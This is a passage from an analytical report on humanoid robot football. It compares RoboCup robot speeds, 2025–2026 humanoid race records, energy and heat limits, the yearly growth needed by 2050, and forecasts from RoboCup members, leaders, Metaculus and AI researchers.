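RoboCup teams report different speeds for the same robot model. Naova's *K1 Product Specifications* (2026) gives the maker's figures for the K1 as 0.5 metres per second walking and 57 degrees per second turning. NUbots' *Robot Specification* (2026) lists both 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second. Hasselbring and colleagues report up to 2 metres per second and 120 degrees per second for B-Human's K1s. For the larger T1, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) give 0.8 metres per second in *UT Austin Villa 2026 Large Robot Division Team Specification*, while Tsinghua Hephaestus (2026), the Large Division champions, give 1.2.

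Every team's K1 has the same body, so B-Human's learned controller must account for most of the fourfold difference between its robots' speed and the maker's figure. The maker may have chosen a cautious figure for ordinary customers, which would exaggerate the improvement. Even so, a team can evidently double or quadruple a robot's speed without changing its motors.

Size explains part of the remaining gap, since a K1 is only 95 centimetres tall. Biologists compare the gaits of large and small animals using the Froude number, v²/(gL), where v is speed, g is gravity and L is leg length. Animals that move in a similar way have similar Froude numbers, so speed should grow with the square root of leg length. A K1 enlarged to 1.80 metres with the same proportions would run at 2 × √(1.80/0.95) = 2.75 metres per second, which is still less than a third of a professional's top speed.

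Average speeds are closer. A footballer who covers 10.8 kilometres in 90 minutes averages 2 metres per second, including time spent standing and walking. A K1 would have to run at top speed for the whole match to cover the same distance.

### The sprint and distance records

In 2024, Rossi and colleagues wrote that the fastest known motor-driven humanoid was Honda's ASIMO, at 9 kilometres per hour, and that Usain Bolt had run almost five times as fast. Humanoids have since run much faster. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 won the 400 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 in 88 seconds, an average of 16.4 kilometres per hour. *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a year later a robot built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid won the 100 metres at an average of 41.7 kilometres per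 hour.

| Distance | Winner in 2025 | Best in 2026 | Average speed in 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Uncertain | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 88 s | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | Not found | 2 min 30 s | 10.0 m/s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s | About 57 min |

Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) gives the 400-metre time, and Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives the half-marathon times. The phone maker Honor built the half-marathon winner, Lightning. Honor's August 2026 announcement gives the 1,500-metre time and Lightning's peak speed of 14.5 metres per second (52 kilometres per hour). A remote-controlled Honor robot finished the half-marathon sooner than Lightning, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring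 rules favoured robots that steered themselves.

Global Times reports that the best 100-metre time of 2025 was over 12 seconds. A time only slightly over 12 seconds is hard to believe, because it would make the best sprinter nearly twice as fast as the winner of the 400 metres. Among people, the average speed of the 100-metre record is about 12% higher than that of the 400-metre record. The 400 metres is a safer basis for comparing the two years.

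Reliability has also improved, though there is less evidence for this than for the gains in speed. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that six of the 21 robots that started the 2025 half-marathon finished. In 2026, one robot fell at the start, another hit a barrier, and only about 40% of the field navigated the course autonomously.

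Lightning's peak of 14.5 metres per second is faster than football requires. It also exceeds the most generous human-like limit RoboCup could set, Bolt's top speed of 12.4 metres per second. Its leg length might be allowed, however. According to Popa, Honor lengthened the legs by 10 centimetres before the games, to 1.05 metres. If the robot's height rose by the same amount from the 1.69 metres that Honor gives, its legs are now 59% of its height, and the Humanoid Soccer League allows up to 70%.

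### What a straight race leaves out

Footballers seldom run 100 metres in a straight line. Most of their sprints cover 10 or 20 metres, so acceleration matters more than top speed, and none of the race reports gives a figure for it. A rough estimate is possible from Lightning's time of 9.32 seconds in trials. If a runner speeds up steadily to a speed v and then holds it, a distance d takes

T = d/v + v/(2a)

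where a is the acceleration. If Lightning reached 14.5 metres per second in that run, a comes to 3.0 metres per second squared, and the first ten metres took 2.6 seconds. If it reached only 12.5, a comes to 4.7 and the first ten metres took 2.1 seconds.

Real runners accelerate hardest at the start, so this method overstates the time. It gives 2.2 seconds for Bolt's record, but he took 1.89. With a similar correction, Lightning would need about 1.8 to 2.3 seconds, compared with about 1.8 for a professional footballer. A robot that beats Bolt over 100 metres may therefore be no quicker than an ordinary winger to a ball ten metres away.

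Stopping is a bigger weakness. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* calls stopping a sprinting robot a major engineering challenge. Dennis Hong of UCLA considered the run a significant milestone, but told the Associated Press that the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

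Footballers also have to brake to turn sharply at speed. Turning at 120 degrees per second while running at 9 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of 19 metres per second squared, nearly twice gravity. Studs don't grip well enough for that, so a player has to slow down, turn and speed up again. A robot that can't brake can't follow a winger who cuts inside, however fast it runs in a straight line.

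At the Beijing games, X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Tien Kung Omni, won its 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that the same team won the 400-metre obstacle race the next day in 4 minutes 11 seconds. Obstacles cut the team's average speed from 8.8 metres per second to 1.6, which is slower than a B-Human robot in a match. People also slow down for obstacles, and the reports don't describe how hard these were, but a factor of 5.5 is large. Guo Yijie, who leads the robots' development, said the hardest part was controlling the whole body based on what the robot perceives. In football, a robot would also have to get around defenders, who move deliberately to block it.

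### Energy

A K1 robot with its standard battery would need about 14 charges to cover the ten kilometres that a professional runs in a match. The maker says the 96-watt-hour battery (48 volts × 2 ampere-hours) lasts 30 minutes at 0.4 metres per second, which gives a range of 720 metres and an average power use of 192 watts. A larger 5-ampere-hour battery lasts 80 minutes, or 1,920 metres at that speed, so the robot would need just over five charges.

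The K1 uses about 25 joules per kilogram of body weight for each metre it walks, while a human runner uses about 4, counted in food energy. The robot's slow pace raises its figure, because its computer and the motors that keep it upright draw power however slowly it walks. At a higher speed, it would spread that energy over more metres.

The half-marathon suggests how far the figure can fall. Suppose Lightning ran the whole way on one battery, which the Associated Press report neither confirms nor rules out, and that the battery made up a quarter of its weight and stored 250 watt-hours per kilogram, a good value for present lithium batteries. Lightning then started with 62.5 watt-hours, or 225,000 joules, per kilogram of total weight, and used at most 11 joules per kilogram per metre over the 21,100 metres. A 76-kilogram footballing robot with the same consumption would need about 2.3 kilowatt-hours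 for ten kilometres, and so a battery of about 9 kilograms, which engineers could build. Repeated sprints would add little, since even a hundred accelerations to 9 metres per second would require only 86 watt-hours of kinetic energy, although losses in the motors would raise the total.

A robot might not need to last 90 minutes on one battery either. FIFA's rules allow a half-time break of up to 15 minutes and don't mention batteries, so a handler could presumably change them then. Robotedge (2026), a Large Division team, puts its T1's running time at about 45 to 60 minutes under competition load. That is already enough for one half, but only at the T1's present speed, which is slower than a footballer's.

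### Heat and motors

Heat is probably a tighter limit than energy. An electric motor's torque, or turning force, rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. An overheated motor has to slow down or stop.

Designers of racing robots constantly work around limits on heat and energy. Han Gang of X-Humanoid told Global Times that swinging the arms fast loads the shoulder joints, heats them and uses so much energy that Tien Kung Omni could not have lasted 400 metres. During training in simulation, the robot instead developed a gait with its hands held up near its face. Over a half-marathon, Han said, the hip joints are the main concern. Honor used liquid cooling, which its engineers largely developed themselves.

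Football may heat a humanoid's motors less than a race does, because players spend most of a match walking or jogging, so the joints can cool between sprints. But it also adds loads that a runner avoids, such as hard braking, kicks, falls and shoves. No humanoid can play football at a professional's pace, so nobody has published motor temperatures under those conditions.

In 2024 Rossi and colleagues thought that existing motors were far behind human muscle in energy, efficiency and torque for their size. They saw some promise in hydraulics and artificial muscles, including carbon nanotube yarns, which they say can produce up to 85 times the force of human muscle. Two years later, a robot driven only by electric motors outran people over several distances. Torque alone no longer seems to be the main limitation. Lightning's strongest joints reach 400 newton-metres. The T1's knee can produce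 130 newton-metres, or 4.3 per kilogram of the robot's mass, compared with roughly 3 for an athlete's knee. Yet Tsinghua Hephaestus, which won the Large Division with the T1, lists its speed as a brisk walk. Sprinting requires torque at high joint speeds on every stride, and a controller that can use it without the robot falling over.

### The yearly rate that 2050 requires

The gap can be turned into a required pace. If an ability grows by the same percentage every year, the rate is

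g = (target / present)^(1/years) − 1

If top speed has to rise fivefold, from 2 to 10 metres per second, in the 24 years between 2026 and 2050, the annual growth factor is the 24th root of 5, or 1.069, so g is 6.9%.

| Ability | 2026 | Target | Multiple | Yearly growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed in play | 2 m/s | 9 m/s | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Top speed in play | 2 m/s | 10 m/s | 5 | 6.9% |
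| Hardest league kick | 10 m/s | 30 m/s | 3 | 4.7% |
| Match length | 20 min | 90 min | 4.5 | 6.5% |
| Field area | 308 m² | 7,140 m² | 23.2 | 14.0% |
| Field length | 22 m | 105 m | 4.8 | 6.7% |

The two rows about the field describe the same change. Area has to grow 14% a year only because length and width each have to grow about 7%, so the field isn't twice as far behind as running speed. The required pace also depends on the starting point. Leipzig's T2 can already run at more than 3 metres per second, and reaching 9 from there requires an increase of only 4.7% a year. Match length also has to increase 4.7% a year, starting from the 30-minute matches in Beijing.

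These rates assume that robots become physically ready in 2050, the year of the match. If they had to be ready by 2040, to leave the ten years of full-scale football that the 2014 roadmap allowed, top speed would have to grow by 12% a year and field area by 25% a year.

Past rates of improvement are available for a few of these abilities, and they range from no improvement to a tripling in one year. The two high-jump results come from TechRadar.

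| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m race, average speed | 4.5 m/s, 2025 | 10.5 m/s, 2026 | 131% |
| Half-marathon, average speed | 2.2 m/s, 2025 | 7.0 m/s, 2026 | 219% |
| High jump | 0.95 m, 2025 | 2.88 m, 2026 | 203% |
| Top speed of large football robots | 2.1 m/s (ARTEMIS), 2024 | Over 3 m/s (T2), 2026 | About 20% |
| Largest humanoid field | 54 m², 2014 | 126 or 308 m², 2026 | 7% or 16% |
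| RoboCup humanoid match | 20 min, 2015 | 20 min, 2026 | 0% |

The races are the best comparisons because the distance stayed the same. If anything, they understate the progress, since Popa notes that people remotely controlled much of what the robots did in 2025. The two football robots are a much weaker basis for a trend because they come from different builders, and the T2's figure describes what it can do rather than what was measured in a match. The lower rate for the field is based on the 14-metre field that RoboCup expected large robots to play on in Incheon, and the higher rate on the 22-metre field in RoboCup's rules.

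### How far to trust the sum

This record looks nothing like steady growth of 7% a year. Between the 2025 and 2026 games, the winning speed over 400 metres rose by as much as it would in twelve and a half years of 6.9% annual growth, while RoboCup's matches have not got longer in eleven years. With progress this uneven, a lack of progress in 2030 would not show that the goal is lost, nor would a doubling be a reason to expect another.

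A higher required rate of improvement also doesn't always mean a harder problem. RoboCup can lengthen matches and enlarge fields by changing its rules, but raising running speed and ball speed requires better robots.

The same robot also needs all of these abilities, and achieving them together is less likely than achieving any one alone. Improving one can make another worse. A bigger battery increases endurance but slows acceleration, and padding softens collisions but adds weight.

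In a match, opponents would target the weakest of these abilities. A robot that runs at 9 metres per second but needs 1.8 seconds to control a pass, the time the Unitree G1 needed in the laboratory, will lose the ball to any nearby defender, and sprinting faster would not help it much.

The formula cannot calculate the percentage improvement still needed in tactics and judgement, because no unit measures skills such as guessing where a teammate will run. Laboratories have produced a few measurements of ball control, but there is no agreed test that both robots and professionals have taken. A table of physical abilities therefore leaves out much of what makes a team world champions. It can show that robots are not ready, but robots could reach human level on every measure in it and still lose every match.

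### Whether the recent jump will continue

Humanoid robotics arguably changed around 2025, when engineers learned to train controllers in simulation and move them to real robots. At about the same time, companies began to build stronger joints in quantity. The two developments complement each other, since a better controller gets more out of the same motor, as B-Human showed with the K1. According to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026), Booster keeps improving its robots' running, sudden stops and recovery from falls, the abilities the sprinters lacked.

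The robot's body is still a hard problem, although the same article argues that the hard problem is now the brain instead. No humanoid has yet run, braked, turned, kicked and been knocked over at anything like a professional's speed, and most of the spectators in Incheon could outrun the robots that won there.

Some of the recent gains can't be repeated, such as the switch from hand-tuned gaits to learned ones. Designers could also specialise the racing robots by choosing long legs, saving energy in the arms and using a padded wall to stop them. A robot footballer needs its arms to help it balance in a duel and break its fall.

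Weight makes the remaining steps harder. The energy of a fall is proportional to the robot's weight times its height, so a 1.80-metre, 76-kilogram robot hits the ground with about seven times the energy of a K1. Rossi and colleagues warned that even robots smaller than a person risk permanent damage when they fall, and that tougher covers combined with powerful motors raise serious safety concerns for human players. Zhang and Chen quote Guo as saying that falls are normal in competition and that getting up is part of the training. That is encouraging, but a full-size robot would have to fall and get up many times in a match without breaking.

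Contact with people is harder still, because a 76-kilogram robot moving at 9 metres per second carries 79 times the kinetic energy of a K1 moving at 2 metres per second. Industrial robots protect people by detecting a collision within milliseconds and stopping. A two-legged robot that stops suddenly mid-stride is likely to fall, possibly onto the person it hit. The Next Web reports that robots with hard kicks have already hurt bystanders at other events.

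Running speed now looks like one of the easier physical targets. Humanoids already exceed the target speed in races, but a robot that can also play still has to match it. If robots' top speed in league football grew by 13% a year, a tenth of the rate seen in the 400 metres, it would pass 9 metres per second in about 2038. Safe contact at that speed and weight could easily take longer, because it depends less on stronger motors than on soft joints, good perception and many hours of cautious play with people.

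## What researchers and forecasters expect

The opinions of people who build football robots are a separate kind of evidence about 2050, because builders can consider things that speeds and scores don't measure, such as which problems remain unsolved after ten years of work. But most of them want the project to succeed, and few have made enough checkable forecasts to have a track record.

### What 39 RoboCup participants said

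*Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers, 2023) provides the fullest evidence of what RoboCup's own members expect. It reports the results of an online questionnaire sent to RoboCup's general mailing list and the lists of the individual leagues. The 39 respondents had been involved in RoboCup for an average of nine and a half years, and included 17 students and 12 professors. Sixteen had experience in the Humanoid League, while others knew only simulated or wheeled robots, or RoboCup's contests in rescue and household work.

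The researchers first asked people to describe, in their own words, the biggest challenges in humanoid robotics over the next decade and for the 2050 goal. They then asked people to rank twelve research areas twice, by importance for 2050 and by how hard it would be to reach the level needed.

| Research area | Rank in difficulty | Rank in importance |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 |
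| Decision-making | 3 | 4 |
| Awareness of surroundings | 4 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Interaction with people | 6 | 9 |
| Energy | 7 | 10 |
| Actuators | 8 | 6 |
| Collaboration between robots | 9 | 7 |
| Natural language | 10 | 12 |
| Computer vision | 11 | 8 |
| Surface material | 12 | 11 |

Locomotion, which includes walking and running, came first in both rankings and was the most common answer when people responded in their own words. Seven people named energy unprompted as a main challenge for 2050, but the group ranked it only tenth in importance.

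No respondent mentioned safety as a challenge for the next decade, and interaction with people ranked ninth in importance. Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues suggest that respondents saw other problems as more urgent, since a robot has to walk reliably before it can deal with opponents. Rossi and colleagues later read the same answers as a sign that many researchers were overlooking the people their robots would play against. This criticism seems fair, because opponents could easily exploit a robot that always gives way.

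### A first match in 2040 and a defeat in 2050

Respondents also estimated when the first full game between people and robots would take place. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, with a median of 2040. One person wrote 9999, which the researchers took to mean never. Two gave dates in the past, perhaps because they were thinking of the trustees' matches. The 2014 roadmap also gave 2040 as the date for full-scale games against people, so some of the 39 respondents may have been repeating the official plan.

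Most of them expected the robots to lose a match in 2050:

| Expected result | People | Share | Mean margin | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human win | 27 | 69% | 12.89 goals | 5 goals |
| Robot win | 8 | 21% | 3.5 goals | 2.5 goals |
| Draw | 4 | 10% | None | None |

Fourteen people thought the robots would not score at all, and two thought the same of the human team.

The mean predicted human winning margin (12.89 goals) is much larger than the median (5) because a few people predicted very large margins. The 27 answers total 348 goals. The lowest 14 can total at most 70, so the other 13 must average more than 21. One extreme answer could account for most of this. If somebody predicted a 200-goal win, the other 26 answers would average only 5.7. The median is the better summary because it would be the same whether the most pessimistic person predicted 20 goals or 200.

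The share of people who expected a robot win, 21%, doesn't measure the robots' chances, because someone who gave the robots a 40% chance would still have predicted a human win. The predicted margins are a better guide to how confident people were. At least half of those who expected a human win predicted a margin of five goals or more, so they presumably thought a robot victory very unlikely. If goals come at random and the champions can expect six to the robots' one, the robots will win only about 1% of matches.

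These doubts deserve some weight because researchers who have spent years on a project usually have reasons to talk up its chances, and the respondents had little to gain by expressing doubt in an online form that looked anonymous. The survey is good evidence that belief in the 2050 goal was far from universal inside RoboCup.

The survey is much weaker evidence of how common the doubts were. RoboCup's tournaments draw more than 3,000 participants, and the 39 people who answered the questionnaire may have been unusually enthusiastic or critical. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of all members who expected a robot win could have been from about 9% to 36%. Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues also don't separate the answers of people who worked with humanoids from those of people who worked on simulations.

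The answers also probably date from the early 2020s, since the paper describes 2040 as two decades after the survey. Respondents had not seen the learned running and kicking of 2025 and 2026, or a humanoid outrun the best human athletes. Asking the same questions at the next tournament would show how much those advances have changed people's minds.

### RoboCup's leaders and their stakes

RoboCup's leaders have mostly avoided giving a date or a probability. When reporters asked about 2050 in July 2014, Veloso, a co-founder, would say only that the field was on the right path. Veloso also suggested that the robots might play outside the following year, according to The New Daily's *Could robots soon beat humans in a World Cup?*, but the Middle Size League still had no outdoor field in 2025.

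Stone has been just as careful, despite a large personal stake. Davidson (2026), in *On the Road to RoboCup 2026 with UT Austin Villa*, names Stone as one of two professors leading a team that has competed for more than two decades. In a World Economic Forum article of September 2022, Stone asked whether football would fall to AI as chess and poker had, or whether the need for "human-like speed and agility" would keep it out of reach, and said that researchers in the field had not settled the matter. Stone's next article on the subject, *Will Robots Triumph over World Cup Winners by 2050?* (2023), also posed the goal as a question. The summary in RoboCup's (2023) announcement of the article praised the goal for inspiring generations of roboticists, which is a reason to keep it even if no one reaches it.

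Ubbo Visser, RoboCup's president, said after the eleven-a-side match in July 2026 that new hardware and AI had put humanoid football "on another level". Although his job includes promoting the competition, he gave no date. The RoboCup Federation described itself as more than halfway to the 2050 goal, but this is true only of the time elapsed, since 29 of the 53 years from 1997 to 2050 have passed. Alessandra Rossi, who co-wrote the survey and became a trustee in 2025, told the website AIhub in January 2026 that the goal was unchanged but the path would have to be adjusted.

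Fernando Ribeiro, another trustee and a robotics professor in Portugal, went further, telling IO+ that the robots would be "quite close" in ten years. He said this after the trustees beat Tech United's robots 4–2 in Eindhoven in 2024. But he also described the 2050 goal as a first match between people and "equally capable robots", which means the robots could lose and still meet it. Nobody can check his ten-year prediction in 2034 unless someone first says how to measure "quite close".

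### Team leaders, robot makers and sceptics

Those who run teams tend to sound more confident. "We think robots can defeat humans by 2050," Thomas Röfer, the spokesperson for B-Human, told AFP in Incheon, as The Namibian reported. Röfer knows the robots better than almost anyone, but he also leads a research project that benefits from public interest. He said that robots "can" win, not that they will, and "humans" is a wider group than the World Cup champions.

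Röfer's reason was recent progress in hardware, including a company's demonstration of a robot that could kick as hard as a person. If the demonstration was representative, that removes one obstacle, but the fastest kick in the laboratory experiments was still much slower than a male professional's average kick.

Shim In-wook, an engineering professor at Inha University in Incheon, told AFP that anyone who builds one robot Messi can build thousands more. This would be an advantage over human teams, which can't copy their best players. But the restrictions that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 would require teammates to differ in ability, which would rule out a team of eleven identical robots.

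Dan Lee, who had coached the University of Pennsylvania's teams since 2002, told reporters in 2014 that the robots had played like five-year-olds in 2002, crowding round the ball, and now showed the basic skills and strategies of ten-year-olds. If robots keep gaining five years of age every twelve years, they will play like 25-year-olds in 2050. But Lee was describing how the games looked, and a team that looks like ten-year-olds may still lose heavily to real ten-year-olds.

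Students on tournament-winning teams describe the goal as an ambition. Changsheng Luo, who leads Tsinghua's Hephaestus team, told Reuters in July 2026 that the team's ultimate goal was to be "the FIFA champion in 2050" (Atlas News, 2026). Taken literally, this would require robots to enter and win the World Cup.

The companies focus on things other than the 2050 goal. In the same Reuters report, Chaoyi Li of Booster Robotics said the company wanted to put affordable, reliable humanoids in every household, and compared them to personal computers. Booster told the Global Times that the field was agreeing on standard hardware, which left teams free to work on vision, decisions and teamwork (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws*). Neither statement gives a date for beating the champions. Booster sells robots and development software, so it benefits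 when teams stop building their own, whether or not robots meet the 2050 goal.

The industry's plans for household robots would help football in some ways, because these robots have to be safe around people, cheap and hard to break. But they don't have to sprint at 9 metres per second or win a tackle, so companies may leave those abilities to university teams. The research arm of the bank Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million humanoids to be at work by 2050, mostly in repetitive, structured jobs that have little in common with football.

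Sceptics have less direct interest in the outcome, though journalists also like stories about robots falling over. Their reasons have changed as the robots have improved. During RoboCup 2017, Digital Trends' *Before robot soccer players can beat humans, they'll need to stop toppling* called the 2050 ambition "optimistic" because the humanoids in one match fell over and kicked unconvincingly. In 2022, *The Challenges Left by the Robot Soccer Tournament*, by the South Korean science writer Jeon, argued that people had an absolute advantage in physical ability and stamina, and that even the best possible humanoid fighting robot would struggle to beat a child of middle-school age.

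Humanoids can now get up by themselves and outrun people over 21 kilometres, so both arguments are now much weaker. Jeon's point about fighting has held up better, because running alone on a road doesn't test how a robot copes with someone pushing it. In July 2026 The Next Web still called the gap to a World Cup team "enormous".

### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a single estimate. Its questions include *When will robots win a game of association football (soccer) against professional human players?* (2023) and "Will RoboCup announce that robots have beaten professional human soccer players before 2050?" Another is whether "an anthropomorphic robot with artificial intelligence" will win a penalty shoot-out against a professional before 1 January 2035 (Metaculus, 2024).

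| Question | Date of estimate | Forecasters | Estimate | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots beat professionals | October 2024 | 9 | August 2048 | 2039–2063 |
| Robots beat professionals | May 2025 | 9 | December 2044 | 2036–2058 |
| RoboCup announces such a win before 2050 | May 2025 | Not shown | 55% | Not shown |
| Robot wins shoot-out before 2035 | March 2025 | 29 | 75% | 30–83% |
| Robot wins shoot-out before 2035 | September 2026 | 39 | 55% | Not shown |

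The forecast date for robots beating professionals moved forward by nearly four years in seven months, but with only nine forecasters, one or two people changing their minds could have caused that. If the probability is spread evenly between December 2044 and July 2058, the Metaculus forecast implies a 59% chance that robots beat professionals by the start of 2050, roughly consistent with the 55% estimate for an announcement by RoboCup.

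Both figures are too high for the 2050 goal itself, because a robot team could beat third-division professionals and still lose heavily to the World Cup champions. The two questions also don't mention humanoids or FIFA's rules. In 2022, Tech United's wheeled robots drew with a team of professional women, who eased off during the match, and then won the shoot-out. The first question opened a year later, so its author presumably wanted a more convincing win.

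The estimate for the shoot-out fell by 20 percentage points while humanoids were learning to kick much harder. The ten newcomers may have been more sceptical than the earlier forecasters, or some people may have lowered their estimates because less time was left. A shoot-out also needs a professional willing to take part and an organiser to stage it, so the answer could be no even if a robot is good enough. The question was still open on Metaculus in September 2026.

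### A forecast about running that events have overtaken

AI researchers have made one forecast about a comparable physical feat that can now be checked. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people in May and June 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when a machine with "a bipedal robot body" could "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". Twenty-eight people answered, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 11.8 years, by the spring of 2028.

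On 19 April 2026, Honor's robot Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds (Fortune, 2026). At that average pace, it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the best human times are over 12.5 minutes. The race doesn't match the survey question exactly, because it was longer and didn't include the world's fastest runners. Lightning also hit a barricade and fell near the end, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But the researchers were asked when the feat would become feasible, and a robot that holds this pace for most of 21 kilometres can hold it for five. Their date was about two years too late, which is a good result for a forecast made ten years ahead.

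*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from October 2023 that included the same question. The survey drew 2,778 researchers and around 250 estimates for each task. The race was not among the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years, so their estimate for it was 2033 at the latest.

RoboCup's own planners were less accurate about running than the AI researchers. In their 2014 roadmap, they scheduled a robot to outrun an Olympic champion in 2040, twelve years after the AI researchers' date for the 5-kilometre race. The comparison is a little unfair because the planners were setting challenges for university football teams, which couldn't afford a racing robot. Still, after struggling with fragile legs every year, they may have found it hard to imagine how quickly a company with more money could improve them.

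AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how a question is worded, and one good forecast doesn't make them reliable about football. In 2023 they gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked the same about every occupation, they gave 2116. Playing professional football is both a task and an occupation. Taken literally, the 2047 forecast implies at least even odds that robots will be better footballers than people before the 2050 deadline, but the 2116 forecast does not.

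Few of the researchers probably had footballers in mind when they chose either date. Asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, 39 people chose one in the category covering arts, entertainment, sports and media, compared with 91 for computing and mathematics. The forecast for "every task" also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after a year of rapid progress in AI. RoboCup's members may have changed their minds just as quickly since their own survey.

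### Where the reasons differ

RoboCup's members, outside observers and companies disagree most about whether the body or the brain is the harder problem. RoboCup's members ranked locomotion first in their survey. By July 2026, The Next Web was saying that the body was no longer the hard part, and Booster was saying much the same about standard hardware. Booster sells robot hardware, so it has a commercial reason to describe the body as a solved problem. Its robots walk and get up well enough for teams to concentrate on software, but they are far slower than professional players.

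Outsiders also judge robots by different achievements. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), a Robohub article first published by The Conversation, calls doing the laundry "the real test". In 2016, AI researchers expected laundry to come first, with machines folding it as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, six years before they could win the 5-kilometre race. Football needs something of both, since a player has to run fast and control a ball that rarely reaches the foot the same way twice.

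Since 2023, robots have improved most in locomotion, the area that RoboCup's members considered hardest. Anyone who expected humans to win in 2050 mainly because robots couldn't run now has good reason to reconsider. There is much less new evidence to ease doubts about decision-making or safe contact with people.
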